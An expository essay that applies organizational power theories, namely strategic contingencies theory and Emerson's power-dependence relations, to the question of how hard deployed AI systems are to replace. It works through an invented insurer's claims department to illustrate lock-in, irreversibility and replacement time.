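# Non-substitutability of deployed AI systems: lock-in, lost expertise and organizational power

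## Strategic contingencies theory and the deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a model together with the prompts, data connections, tools, tests and permissions through which an organization uses it in its regular work. The system is non-substitutable when the organization cannot get the same performance from another source, or can do so only with great difficulty. Sociologists developed the idea of substitutability long before such systems existed, to explain why some departments of a firm have more influence than others. In their best-known account, strategic contingencies theory (1971), a department's power depends on how well it deals with unpredictable events, how closely its work is tied to other departments' work, and how hard it is to replace. An organization that hands a department's work to an AI system may recreate these conditions, and it is not obvious who would then hold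 the power.

An imaginary home insurer has a claims department of sixty people, who read reports of burst pipes and storm damage, check the policy, estimate the cost and decide whether to pay. The department hands most of this work to an AI system that runs on a language model from an outside provider, a company that trains the model and sells access to it. Finance begins to base its reserves (the money set aside for claims still to be paid) on the system's estimates. Repair firms get their jobs from it, and the telephone staff read its notes to customers. Three years later, the head of claims wants to remove the system because its price has gone up and she distrusts its handling of water damage. By then forty of the sixty handlers have left, three other groups depend on the system's output, and nobody can say exactly how it arrives at an estimate. She has the authority to switch it off,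 but if that would harm the company too much for her to do it, somebody has gained power over the company that they did not have before.

### Power as a property of departments

Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989) that the theory began with a footnote in a 1962 textbook about a forthcoming book by the French sociologist Michel Crozier. In that book, published as *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. Hickson proposed to colleagues at the University of Alberta that they develop and test the idea, and they added ideas from two other sociologists, David Mechanic and Joan Woodward. The result was *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971).

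In that paper, power means that one social unit determines another's behaviour. *Characteristics of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty, Task Interdependence and Their Relationship to Subunit Power* (Dulz, 1976), a doctoral thesis that builds on the theory, groups this idea with the political scientist Robert Dahl's, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If the insurer's finance department moves its closing date because the claims department cannot deliver estimates sooner, claims has determined what finance does. Such a definition leaves it unclear whether the unit has to do this deliberately, which becomes awkward once part of the unit is a machine.

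Most earlier writers had studied power between individuals, chiefly between managers and their subordinates. Hickson and colleagues instead studied subunits, the departments or sections of an organization, and traced their power to the division of labour. An organization divides the task of dealing with uncertainty among its subunits, which makes them depend on one another. Because they seldom depend on one another equally, some become more powerful. On this view, a purchasing manager who always gets her way does so largely because of purchasing's place in the flow of work, and her successor would probably inherit the advantage.

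Some evidence supports putting the department before the person when explaining power. Dulz cites a 1969 study by Stagner of 217 executives in 109 companies, which found no sign that a strong personality would prevail over a subunit with a strong power base. He also argues that only people can exercise power, so calling a marketing department powerful means that its members' situation gives them options that members of a weaker department lack. This leaves room for a department in which software does much of the work, since the department can keep its position among the others while its staff shrinks.

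### Coping, substitutability and centrality

In strategic contingencies theory, three variables contribute to a subunit's power. One is how much the subunit copes with uncertainty, defined as a lack of information about future events that makes alternatives and their outcomes unpredictable. A subunit copes by dealing with those events so that other parts of the organization can work without disturbance. The hypothesis is that the more a subunit copes with uncertainty, the more power it has.

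Facing uncertainty gives a department power only if the department copes with it. If a storm brings in four thousand claims in a weekend and the department lets them pile up, the disruption spreads to finance and the repair firms. Hickson and colleagues distinguish three ways of coping. A subunit can prevent the unpredictable event, as a maintenance crew does when it services a machine before it fails. It can supply information in advance, as a forecasting system does. Or it can absorb the event afterward, as the insurer's claims system does. Some of these benefits are more visible than others. Everyone notices when storm claims stop moving, whereas other departments see little evidence that a forecast prevented a shortage.

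Substitutability is the organization's ability to obtain the same performance from another source, such as another department, new recruits, an outside contractor or, today, a different machine. The hypothesis is that the less substitutable a subunit's activities are, the more power the subunit has.

Centrality has two components, and the theory hypothesizes that each increases a subunit's power. Pervasiveness is the number of other activities that depend on the subunit's work, and immediacy is how soon they would suffer if that work stopped. If the insurer's claims work stopped, its repair firms would be idle within a day. Finance would be unaffected until it had to set its reserves at the end of the quarter, although the damage by then could be larger. A subunit can also be high on one component and low on the other. An internal audit team may deal with every department, yet be absent for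 a month before anyone else's work stops.

A further hypothesis, which ties these together, is that the more contingencies a subunit controls, the greater its power. A contingency is a requirement of other subunits' work that depends on what this subunit does, and it is strategic when it matters to the whole organization. As Dulz quotes the 1971 paper, subunits "control contingencies for one another's activities and draw power from the dependencies thereby created".

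The variables therefore have to combine to produce power. An archivist at the insurer might be the only person who understands the card index of policies that lapsed before 1980. Nobody could replace her quickly, but hardly anyone needs the index, so she would have little leverage to get a larger budget because the company would not miss her work if she withheld it. The post room would also have little leverage. Every department wants its documents scanned by ten in the morning, but a contractor could take over the scanning within a week.

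How the variables combine affects how much power a unit has. Suppose one could score coping, difficulty of replacement and centrality from 0 to 1. The archivist might get 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and a middling department 0.5 on each. If power were the sum of the scores, the archivist would have four fifths of the department's power (1.2 against 1.5). If it were the product, she would have less than a tenth (0.01 against 0.125). The argument about control fits the product better, since a unit controls very little when nobody depends on it. Dulz reports that when members of the same team tested the theory in seven manufacturing firms, they found no single variable highly related to power. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, found partial support for a version in which control of contingencies moderates the effect of the other variables. An AI system may therefore be very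 hard to remove and still give nobody much leverage, if it does something the organization could go without.

### Routinization, and the mechanics of the tobacco plants

According to strategic contingencies theory, a department becomes easier to replace and loses power when its own work is routinized, or reduced to set procedures. Once its way of coping is written down, a newcomer or an outside firm can follow the instructions. But a department that imposes routines on other people's work may well gain power, as a planning office does when its schedule prevents surprises on the shop floor.

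Crozier supplied the standard illustration. One of his two main cases, the "Industrial Monopoly", was the French state tobacco manufacture. Rules in its plants covered almost everything, from output to the assignment of jobs, and the one serious event they could not settle in advance was a machine breakdown. Production workers suffered when a machine stopped, but only the maintenance workers could repair it, and they took care to keep it that way. Drawings and written repair instructions had disappeared from the plants. The maintenance workers taught one another by word of mouth and explained nothing to outsiders, and an operator who tried to adjust her own machine committed a grave offence. Supervisors could not judge whether a repair was taking longer than necessary. As a result, the maintenance workers had a great deal of influence over production, although they had no formal authority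 over it.

All the theory's variables are present in this case. The mechanics coped with the main uncertainty in the plant, and production stopped at once without them. They had also partly made themselves irreplaceable. Other mechanics could have learned to repair the cigarette machinery from a manual, but there was no manual. The case also supports the remark in Crozier's introduction that standardization and predictability seem to bring an "increasing dependence on the indispensable human means". Control over the one thing the rules did not cover became more valuable as they governed everything else more thoroughly.

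Crozier called his method clinical, and wrote that its findings hold directly only for the case under study and provide examples rather than laws. He also thought that the behaviour he saw was partly due to French culture. His study of the tobacco plants shows that a group can gain power in this way, but not how often it happens. For that reason, Hickson's team later chose small breweries and packaging factories with the same simple set of departments and measured the variables there.

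Deploying an AI system involves a lot of routinization. The insurer has to write instructions for the claims system, collect old cases with their correct outcomes and decide which payments need a human signature. If those documents are good, another team or supplier could use them, and the theory implies that the claims department has become easier to replace. But much of the procedure may never be written down. A language model can estimate the cost of a flooded kitchen from patterns it acquired in training, in a form that the insurer cannot read or transfer to another system. The company then has about as little access to this knowledge as the supervisors had to the mechanics' knowledge, even if nobody has deliberately hidden it.

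### Emerson's equation

The 1971 theory deals with departments inside one organization. The insurer's provider is outside it, so an older and more general theory suits that relation better. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relation, and he objected to the habit of treating it as an attribute of a person or group. The same person often dominates one acquaintance and gives way to another, so "X has power" means little unless we specify over whom.

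He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A can potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

Pab = Dba  
Pba = Dab

A's power over B is a potential that may go unused for years. It shows only when A demands something that B does not want to do. B's dependence on A rises with B's motivational investment in goals that A mediates, which is roughly how much B wants what A can provide. It falls as those goals become more available outside the relation. Emerson compared these two factors to demand and supply, and left exactly how they combine to empirical research.

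Substitutes reduce dependence by making what a party needs available elsewhere, but their effect depends on the difficulty and expense of switching to them. In Emerson's example, a worker with another job offer depends less on his employer if taking the offer would involve little travel or similar burdens. Three other companies sell models comparable to the insurer's, but if moving to one of them would take fourteen months and a second set of staff, those models reduce its dependence by much less than their number suggests.

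Because there are two equations, both parties can have power at once. Emerson calls the difference, Pab minus Pba, the power advantage. An insurer that accounts for a tiny fraction of its provider's revenue depends on the provider far more than the provider depends on it, so the provider has a large power advantage. A government department that is one of the provider's largest customers might be in a balanced relation with it, in which the two depend heavily and equally on each other. Each side can still exert a great deal of control over the other in such a relation.

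Emerson also described what weaker parties do about their position. Some of it he called cost reduction, a change of values that makes the stronger party's demands less painful to meet. If the head of claims rewrites her payment policy to suit the system's habits, she has done this. The friction goes away, the dependence remains, and she is just as exposed to the next demand. Balancing operations, by contrast, alter the dependence itself, and the equations allow exactly four:

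- The weaker party can want the goal less. The insurer could go back to handling large claims by hand.
- It can cultivate other sources, for instance by keeping a second provider's model in working order.
- The stronger party can come to value what the weaker one offers, as when a provider wants a well-known insurer on its list of customers.
- The stronger party can lose its own alternatives. Customers who negotiate as a group achieve this, because the provider can no longer turn from one to the next.

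Which of these will occur depends, he wrote, on the conditions of the concrete case.

Both theories are concerned with alternatives, but they do not fit together neatly. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, argue that a subunit's power comes from the interdependence of workflows across the whole organization, not from the balance of exchange between two subunits. If they are right, Emerson's equation is a poor guide to the insurer's claims and finance departments, which do not choose each other and cannot easily leave. The equation is still a reasonable description of the insurer and its provider, which are parties to a contract.

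### The parts of a deployed AI system

Whether "the AI" is hard to replace is several questions in one, because the work in the claims department depends on five things that different people control. The model is the trained network that turns a claim report into an estimate or a draft decision. The provider supplies access to the model, sets the price and terms, and decides how long each version stays available. The application fits the model to the job and consists of the prompts, the tests that check the model's answers, the permissions that limit what it may do, and the screens on which handlers see the results. Integrations are the data connections and tools that link the application to the rest of the company's software. The operating staff watch the system, take over the cases it cannot settle, and change the prompts when the rules change. The provider and staff are, strictly speaking,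 outside the deployed system, but its performance depends on both.

| Part | In the insurer's claims department | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads reports and estimates costs | The provider, or whoever runs a copy if the model is open-weight |
| Provider | The company that sells access to the model | Its own management, within the contract |
| Application | Claims prompts, a file of test cases, payment limits, the handlers' screens | The insurer, or a software firm it has hired |
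| Integrations | Links to the policy database, the payment system and finance's reserve figures | The insurer's IT department and the makers of the connected software |
| Operating staff | The twenty remaining handlers and those who maintain the prompts | The claims department |

The model and the provider can change independently. When a model is open-weight, its trained parameters are public and others can run it without its maker, so the insurer could keep the model and change the company that hosts it. Providers also replace old versions of a model with new ones, so the insurer's model can change while its provider stays the same.

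The difficulty of replacing one part is also a poor guide to the difficulty of replacing the others. The insurer might switch models in an afternoon, then take months to learn whether the old prompts and test cases still give sound results. Or it might have an excellent second model ready but lack people who can tell a fair estimate for water damage from a bad one. The handlers' judgement would then be scarce, and the twenty who remain would be in much the same position as the mechanics in the tobacco plants.

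## Whether hard-to-replace departments really had more power

Four of the five researchers who published the theory tested it three years later. *Structural conditions of intraorganizational power* (Hinings, Hickson and colleagues, 1974) compares four departments in each of seven small breweries and packaging factories, 28 in all. The firms had matching departments, so the researchers could compare one firm's accounting or production department with another's. Hickson recalls that the team designed its data collection for this test and used several methods, which made the results less dependent on the wording of a single questionnaire.

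Coping with uncertainty mattered most for power, followed by immediacy, non-substitutability and pervasiveness, according to the summary in Lucas (1983), *Organizational Power and the Information Services Department*. Coping alone was not enough. Powerful departments tended to have high or moderate scores on more than one variable, and immediacy had its largest effect where the urgent work also reduced uncertainty for others. Production had the most power and accounting the least.

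The 28 departments are weaker evidence for this ranking than their number suggests, because the same four kinds of department recurred in all seven firms. The study therefore largely compared four kinds of work. If production usually has more power than accounting in a brewery, anything that distinguishes the two will look like a source of power. Seven firms from two industries are too few to separate the variables cleanly, so the difference between second and third place should not carry much weight.

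### The computing department

Lucas chose the information services department, which seemed to meet all the theory's conditions. By the early 1980s, many firms had one to run their computers and write their programs. In his example, a budget manager's staff used to prepare statements by hand, and if they fell behind, she could arrange overtime or hire temporary help. After the work moved to the computer, she could only wait and hope that information services would finish on time and without serious errors. The department also seemed hard to replace, because switching to a new computer staff would cause chaos and the old staff had usually documented their systems poorly. Lucas therefore predicted that information services would have a lot of power.

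Lucas surveyed 136 managers in 40 plants belonging to three multinational firms, which made industrial containers, electronic equipment and chemicals. His questionnaire drew partly on the one from 1974. The managers rated five departments on scales from 1 to 7. The power score averaged their answers to four questions about how much power each department had from contributing to profits, preventing disruptions, solving problems and its formal position. A separate influence score covered decisions such as pricing, new products and capital budgets. To measure substitutability, Lucas asked how difficult each department would be to replace.

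| Department | Power | Influence | Difficulty of replacement | Severity of a stoppage | Other departments' dependence on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.70 | 4.97 | 4.96 | 6.53 | 5.64 |
| Engineering | 5.10 | 4.64 | 5.25 | 5.31 | 4.49 |
| Marketing | 4.71 | 4.95 | 4.55 | 5.06 | 3.95 |
| Accounting | 3.86 | 4.19 | 4.17 | 4.26 | 5.43 |
| Information services | 3.43 | 2.97 | 4.35 | 4.68 | 4.72 |

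Information services ranked last in both power and influence. Other managers thought that it helped them cope with uncertainty and that a stoppage there would affect the firm fairly soon. But they also saw its work as routine, expected a stoppage to do limited damage, and thought only accounting would be easier to replace.

The result is evidence against Lucas's prediction more than against the theory. Across the five departments, the variables were related to power in the expected direction, and a department that scored low on most of them also had little power. Lucas was wrong to assume that a computing department would score high. He had judged it by what would happen if its staff left, whereas the managers judged it by what they saw of its work.

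One explanation he offers for the gap is that the theory leaves out how closely a department's work relates to the organization's mission. In a factory, production adds the value, and the computers in these plants mostly processed transactions in the background. He expected computing staff to be more powerful in banks and service firms. He also thinks managers did not recognize some of the department's power. They noticed the one program that was giving trouble and forgot the many that ran every day, including some that the plant could hardly do without, such as inventory control. His last explanation is that senior managers did not regard information services as essential and left it out of their planning, partly because it had performed badly in the past.

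A follow-up study, *Senior Management, the Locus of Decision Making and the Management Services Department* (Lucas and Palley, 1985), reports the views of the chief executives of 37 plants in the same firms. The executives rated the computing department's tasks as difficult and its job requirements as unclear, whereas the department managers had seen its work as routine. Yet the executives still considered it by far the least important of the five departments for the plant's success. This favours the explanation based on mission over the one based on ignorance, at least for the chief executives. *Organizational power and the information services department: a reexamination* (Saunders and Scamell, 1986) used basically the same procedures as Lucas's earlier study and found similar results. It is therefore less likely that his three firms were unusual, but any fault in his questions would have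 affected both studies.

### Control of contingencies as a condition

If a department can be hard to replace and still have little power, some other factor must determine when being hard to replace gives it power. Saunders examined whether that factor was control of strategic contingencies. She used questionnaires and interviews from 54 administrators at five universities to compare the original theory with a modified one in which control is a moderating variable.

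A moderating variable changes the strength of the relationship between two other variables. Under the modified theory, being hard to replace gives a department considerable power if it controls something other departments need, but very little if it doesn't, as with the insurer's archivist.

She had 54 respondents at five institutions, and a moderating effect is harder to detect than a simple one, so the partial support she found is about as much as could be expected. The result agrees with the finding from the breweries and packaging factories that power was associated with combinations of scores, and it describes the computing departments reasonably well too.

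### Who decides what is strategic

Lucas appeals to the organization's mission but does not ask how a plant comes to have one mission and not another. Clegg had already objected, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, that the theory is really one of managerial influence and takes for granted the context of power in which that influence operates. Departments gain influence by dealing with whatever the organization treats as critical, but somebody has the power to decide what is critical. Once a brewery's owners and senior managers decide that it must meet its delivery dates even if the accounts are late, the production department's advantage over accounting follows easily.

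Koot, in *Sociological analysis of organizational power*, applied Clegg's suggestions to the maintenance mechanics in Crozier's cigarette factory. The mechanics' power over production depended on their skill and on the missing repair manuals, but also on an employer that wanted steady output and put up with their monopoly. They would have had less power over an employer willing to stop the machines for three months while it trained new mechanics.

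The same objection applies to substitutability. Lucas gives the example of a legal department, which is unlikely to be powerful if outside counsel can provide all of its services at an acceptable cost. Senior management decides what cost is acceptable, and a board that badly wants to get rid of its lawyers may accept a cost that another board would refuse. How hard a department is to replace therefore depends partly on how much those in authority are willing to lose by replacing it.

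A defender of the theory can reply that it was meant to explain differences between departments, and that it may do this well even if it takes the organization's goals as given. This is fair, although it makes the theory narrower than its title suggests. Another option is to add authority to the explanation. *Structural Sources of Intraorganizational Power* (Astley and Sachdeva, 1984) treats hierarchical authority, control of resources and network centrality as three separate sources of power that can conflict. On that view, a chief executive who excludes the computing department from planning is using one source of power against another, so the department's low influence is no longer surprising. But this broader theory is harder to test, because almost any distribution of power would fit some balance of the three.

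### Workflow or exchange

Astley and Zajac object to a different part of the explanation. They trace a department's power to its place in the organization's workflow, and report that their findings support this view. They conclude that the power relation between two departments makes sense only in terms of where both sit in the wider system. A brewery's bottling hall, for example, has to take the beer that arrives from the brewhouse, when it arrives, rather than bargain over it. The plant's layout and schedule determine how much each department can disrupt the other.

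Much of this is compatible with the original theory. Hickson and colleagues also traced power to the division of labour, and both components of centrality describe a position in the workflow. The criticism is more damaging to accounts that treat departments as trading partners, each with its own alternatives. Substitutability is the variable closest to those accounts, since it corresponds to what Emerson called the availability of a goal outside the relation. If Astley and Zajac are right, a department's position should explain most of its power, and the lack of a substitute should matter mainly because it keeps others from taking over that position.

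### Non-substitutability by itself

In Lucas's data, departments that were harder to replace did have more influence and power. But when he used several variables together to predict the ratings, coping with uncertainty entered the equations for all five departments, while difficulty of replacement was important only for accounting and engineering. He used stepwise regression, which adds one variable at a time and stops when another would not significantly improve the prediction. If two variables largely overlap, this procedure can keep one and drop the other almost by chance, so a variable's absence from an equation is weak evidence that it has no effect.

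Evidence from outside manufacturing gives less support to the idea that non-substitutability brings power. A test in the 1980s covered 27 subunits of nine Israeli health clinics, which were much smaller and simpler organizations. Pervasiveness and coping with uncertainty were both related to a subunit's power. Once the analysis controlled for both, non-substitutability had no significant effect. With only 27 subunits, the test could easily have missed a modest effect, though it would probably have detected a large one.

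Crawford (1997), in *Information As a Strategic Contingency*, had a much larger sample, with usable answers from the library directors of 416 American liberal arts colleges. He studied changes over the 1980s and measured a library's power by its share of the college budget, the size of its staff, and the director's own view of whether its power had changed. He measured substitutability with three questions, on whether other parts of the college could perform the library's functions, how hard it was to hire librarians with technical skills, and how far librarians were responsible for choosing the collection. He then used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly with each other.

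The theory's variables accounted for 76 percent of the variance in the strongest of these matches, and Crawford concluded that the core of the theory held up. But that match was between growth in total staff and growth in the library's professional and other staff, which together make up the total, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The second match, at 58 percent, was between the directors' perception of their library's power and their perception of its centrality. In both matches, none of the three substitutability questions had a weight larger than 0.07, while the leading variables had weights above 0.9. One of the questions had a weight of 0.27 in a third match, but that match explained only 4 percent of the variance. The study compared libraries with one another, not with other departments of the same college, so it is an indirect test of a theory about how power is distributed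 inside an organization.

The way researchers measured power may also have made non-substitutability look like a weaker source of power than it is. Lucas's power score included the power a department had from preventing disruptions and solving problems, and his coping score included warning other departments of problems. This overlap was bound to make the two scores correlate to some extent, whereas difficulty of replacement had no such overlap with power. It is also unclear whether the ratings captured power in the theory's sense. The managers' scores for power and influence were only moderately correlated, at between 0.37 and 0.52 depending on the department, although both were supposed to reflect a department's weight in the plant. *What B would otherwise do*, a critique of power concepts in organizational theory, points out that detecting power often requires knowing what people would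 have done without it, and argues that organizational theorists relied on untested assumptions about this. A rating from 1 to 7 does not provide that knowledge, and may instead reflect a department's prestige or its success in a recent budget dispute.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Lucas collected all his data at one time and acknowledges that the data cannot establish causality. A department with a large budget can hire rare specialists, build systems that only its own staff understand and persuade management not to use contractors. It would then be hard to replace because it was already powerful, and a survey would show the same correlation.

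Being hard to replace may protect the power that a department gets from coping with uncertainty or from its place in the workflow. These tests fit that explanation better than the idea that being hard to replace is enough to give a department power, which none of them supports. Accounting in Lucas's plants may have lacked this protection. Other departments depended on it almost as much as on production, yet it had far less power than production, and the managers thought it the easiest of the five departments to replace. They also expected a stoppage in accounting to do the least damage, so being easy to replace may only partly explain why it had less power.

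## What it means for an AI system to be non-substitutable

Lucas could ask managers how difficult each department would be to replace because they all knew roughly what replacement involved, which was hiring other people or paying an outside company. The study of breweries and packaging factories made the same assumption. Dulz reports that it measured substitutability by how easily a firm could obtain personnel, judged by the education and training a job required, the difficulty of hiring, legal restrictions and the number of tasks the firm contracted out. People are only one of several possible replacements for the insurer's claims system, so a single rating of how difficult it would be to replace would not mean much.

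A deployed AI system is non-substitutable for a task, relative to a particular substitute, when that substitute could not do the task to an acceptable standard within a given time and cost. Changing any of these conditions can change whether the system is substitutable. An insurer's claims system may be easy to replace for stolen bicycles but not for water damage. Another model might match its estimates after two months of testing but not after two days, and a firm of surveyors might match them at once for eight times the price.

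Calling a system non-substitutable without qualification is a much stronger claim, because it means that no available substitute or mix of substitutes would do. The insurer might give small claims to another model and large ones to surveyors, even if neither could take over the whole job. Senior management also partly chooses the limits on time, cost and quality, as with Lucas's legal department.

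Financial regulators already use a definition of this kind. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers the computing services that banks, insurers and other financial firms buy from outside, whether or not they involve AI. Under the act, supervisors judge how substitutable a provider is by whether real alternatives exist, "even partial", and by the money, time and risk of moving to one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) measures this by the share of firms for which no other provider has the capacity to supply the same service, and the share for which moving would be "highly difficult", which it does not define.

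Supervisors calculate both shares separately for each category of firm, such as banks or insurers. A provider meets this part of the test if either share reaches 10 percent in any category. It may therefore count as hard to substitute even if nine in ten insurers could leave it without much trouble. This makes sense for a supervisor concerned with the whole financial system, but an individual insurer can learn very little from it about its own position.

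### Four kinds of substitute

A newer version from the same provider is usually the quickest substitute. The contract, the data connections and the handlers' screens can mostly stay as they are, so the main work is testing.

Switching to another provider's model also requires a new contract and new connections. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that applications built around one model's idiosyncrasies may be costly to "transplant".

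Conventional software follows rules that programmers write. It is predictable, and the insurer could run it for years without a model provider, but somebody has to be able to state the rules. For example, it could look up the payment for a stolen bicycle in a table, but it could not tell from a plumber's letter whether a pipe had burst or had been leaking for months.

People did all of this work before the system arrived. The people who replace it might be the insurer's remaining handlers, new recruits or contractors, and they can deal with unforeseen cases. But they are slow to hire and train, and after some years without practice there may be few left with the right skills.

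A system may be easy to replace with one kind of substitute and impossible to replace with another. Suppose the insurer has a tool that summarizes recorded telephone calls. Several other models could take over this work immediately, but no set of written rules could do it. A second tool compares fifty thousand payments an hour with a list of stolen account numbers. An ordinary program could do this, but no team of clerks could keep up.

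Which substitutes count also depends on why the organization wants a replacement. The head of claims objects to the provider's price, so a newer version from the same provider does not solve her problem, even if it would fit smoothly. If her objection were to a fault in the current version, the newer one might solve the problem completely. If a court ruled that only a person may refuse a claim, both models and the conventional program would be ruled out for that decision.

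Evidence from banking suggests that services that are hard to move to another provider are often also hard to bring back in house. ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the euro area's largest banks, distinguishes between the two. Measured by budget, 82 percent of the critical work that banks had outsourced to external providers was difficult or impossible to move to another provider. Of that 82 percent, 95 percent was also difficult or impossible to bring back in house. About 78 percent of the total was therefore hard to replace either way, and only about 4 percent was hard to move but manageable in house.

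These figures cover all outsourcing, and a bank that takes a service back may run its own software instead of having people do the work. Banks also report the figures themselves, and a bank that has never tried to move a service can only guess how hard it would be. The category "difficult or impossible" combines expensive eighteen-month projects with moves that cannot be made at all. Even so, the overlap is large enough that an organization should not assume its own staff will be able to take over when no other provider can.

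An organization can also reduce its dependence on a system by changing the task. Dulz criticizes the brewery study for measuring only how hard it was to replace personnel. He argues that a firm could replace everyone who does a task and leave the task as it was, or change the task and keep the same people. The insurer, for example, could pay every claim below 300 euros without an estimate. It would overpay some customers, but it would no longer need a substitute for that part of the system's work.

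Dulz doubts that organizations readily substitute parts of their most important work. He draws on the organization theorist James Thompson, who held that organizations go to great lengths to protect their core technology. Substituting part of that core would alter the whole organization, so Dulz expects substitution mostly at the edges, particularly for services that outside firms already sell, such as advertising and market research. An AI system that drafts the insurer's advertisements is at the edge in this sense, unlike one that decides its claims.

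### Usefulness, lock-in, irreversibility and dependence on AI

A system's usefulness is the difference between having it and having nothing in its place, but its substitutability depends on how it compares with the next best alternative. If the claims system saves the insurer five million euros a year and a rival would save 4.9 million, the system is very useful, but losing it costs only 100,000 euros a year plus the cost of the move.

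European supervisors keep these two questions apart when they decide which technology providers are critical to the financial system. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third Party Providers* (2025), they used four criteria: the damage a large failure would do, the importance of the firms that rely on the provider, how concentrated that reliance is, and substitutability. A provider must meet the thresholds for both damage and substitutability to pass the first stage of the assessment, so one whose failure would disrupt half the market does not qualify if its customers could easily switch.

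An organization is locked in when switching costs keep it with a system it would not choose if it were starting afresh. A system can be non-substitutable without lock-in. The insurer may be content with its claims system because no other comes close to it. The insurer could also be locked in to a system that it is able to replace. Suppose a rival system would save 200,000 euros a year more than the present one, but switching would cost 900,000. If the insurer plans three years ahead, it will stay, because the gain of 600,000 would not cover the cost. But if the present system vanished, the insurer could pay the 900,000 and be working normally again in a month.

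Lock-in can also develop when competing technologies differ little in quality. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, cites the economist Brian Arthur's account of path dependence, in which a technology's early adoption brings investment, skills and complementary products that encourage further adoption. The technology can then remain in use even if the alternatives are not fundamentally inferior. An organization in that position has substitutes that would have served it equally well had it started with them, but they are of little help if it has to switch quickly.

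Irreversibility differs from non-substitutability because it concerns whether an organization can get back to where it was. An insurer that has automated its claims handling may never be able to rebuild its old department, because the handlers have retired or taken other jobs, but it might still be able to replace the AI system easily with another provider's model. If the insurer could instead train a new department in three years, its decision to automate would be reversible, but it would have no handlers to substitute for the system in the meantime.

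An organization's dependence on AI in general is determined by how well it could work without any AI models. An insurer that can switch freely among ten models from ten companies doesn't depend on any one of them, but it still depends on AI if neither conventional software nor people could do the work. Schieferdecker makes a similar distinction when she defines digital sovereignty as the ability to choose between relevant alternatives and switch where necessary, which does not require complete independence from outside providers. The insurer with ten models does well by that standard, but a legal ban on automated claims decisions, or a flaw common to all ten models, would affect it as badly as it would an insurer with only one.

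### Three hard cases

Under the definition above, even a valuable system is substitutable if it has ten rivals that are equal in the ways that matter to the organization. Ten models may get the same score on a public test and still differ in how well they handle the insurer's water-damage claims, or only one may have a working connection to the insurer's policy database. Capacity matters too, which is why the Commission's measure refers to an alternative provider with the "required capacity". If a large provider failed and thousands of customers approached the same rivals in the same week, some would have to wait.

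A mediocre system that nobody knows how to remove is more awkward. Suppose the insurer has an old model that sorts incoming letters and gives each one a code. It makes many mistakes, and almost any newer model would sort better. But over the years other programs have come to use the codes for purposes such as reporting fraud and setting next year's premiums, and nobody has a complete list of these uses. The insurer therefore cannot say what a replacement would have to do.

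Dulz thought that activities are harder to replace when others do not clearly understand them, and that a department could protect itself by controlling information about its work. The old model fits the first claim, though nobody hid anything. It may also only seem non-substitutable. If the insurer spent a month tracing where the codes go, it might find that two programs need them and that both would accept codes from another source. Until someone checks, a system that is merely poorly documented can look the same as one that is very hard to replace.

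Dulz also mentions control over how difficult a task appears, since a task that looks simple is more likely to be considered for substitution. The people who maintain an AI system and the company that sells it both benefit if it looks hard to replace. Testing another model on last month's claims provides better evidence than either party's opinion.

A system that an organization could replace in a year but not in a week is substitutable over the longer period and non-substitutable over the shorter one. Which period matters depends on how long the organization can manage without the system's work.

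### Replacement time and the tolerable gap

Replacement time is the time from when an organization decides to replace a system, or loses it, until a substitute performs acceptably. The tolerable gap is the longest the organization can go without the system's work before serious harm occurs. If the system stops without warning and the replacement time is longer than the tolerable gap, the organization has no adequate substitute for that emergency, even if good ones are for sale.

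The tolerable gap is related to immediacy in strategic contingencies theory, but it is usually longer because organizations can tolerate some disruption. The insurer might accept its repair firms being idle for a week.

The following figures are invented. The insurer's 60 handlers used to settle 20 claims a day each, or 1,200 in all, and 1,200 claims still arrive every working day. Eight more handlers have left since the head of claims first thought of removing the system, and the remaining 12 can settle only 240 claims a day. If the AI stops, the backlog will grow by 960 claims each working day. Managers believe that the company can carry a backlog of 4,800 before customers in damaged homes start to suffer serious harm, so the tolerable gap is five working days.

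| Substitute | Replacement time (working days) | Backlog if the AI stops without notice | Backlog with 60 working days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version from the same provider | 10 | 9,600 | None |
| Another provider's model | 50 | 48,000 | None |
| 48 newly hired and trained handlers | 120 | 115,200 | 57,600 |

The table omits conventional software because it could settle only the simplest claims. Without notice, no substitute would be ready in time. Even the newer version would take twice as long as the insurer can wait. With 60 days' notice, the insurer could install either model before the old system stopped. Hiring staff would still leave 60 days uncovered and create a backlog twelve times larger than the insurer can tolerate.

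The hiring figures are based on all 48 recruits starting on the last day, but in practice they would arrive gradually. If their numbers rose evenly over the 120 days, the backlog would be about half as large, at 57,600 without notice and 14,400 with it. Even the smaller backlog is three times what the company can bear. The table also doesn't show that the restored department would never clear the backlog without overtime or extra staff, because its 60 handlers can settle 1,200 claims a day and 1,200 new ones arrive.

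The tolerable gap also varies with circumstances. If the system failed just after a storm had left 4,000 claims waiting, the insurer would have room for only 800 more and would pass its limit before the end of the first day. An estimate based on an average week may greatly overstate the tolerable gap for an insurer, because customers need its systems most when those systems are under the greatest strain.

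Besides getting notice, the insurer could change the result by running another provider's model in parallel on a sample of each day's claims and comparing its estimates with the main system's. The contract, the connections and most of the testing would then be finished before any emergency. If moving all the work across took three days, the backlog would reach 2,880, well within the limit. Running the second model costs money every month, and it has to be updated as the rules change, or it will be out of date when the insurer needs it.

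Retaining more staff lengthens the gap the insurer can tolerate but does not shorten the time needed to replace the system. With 36 handlers instead of 12, only 480 claims a day would go uncovered, and the backlog would take ten days to reach 4,800. The newer version would arrive just in time. The insurer would have to pay 24 more salaries for people it does not need on an ordinary day, and they would need enough practice to stay competent. The AI system and the products that could replace it are the same in all these variations, so whether the insurer can do without the system depends on advance notice, parallel running and the number of handlers.

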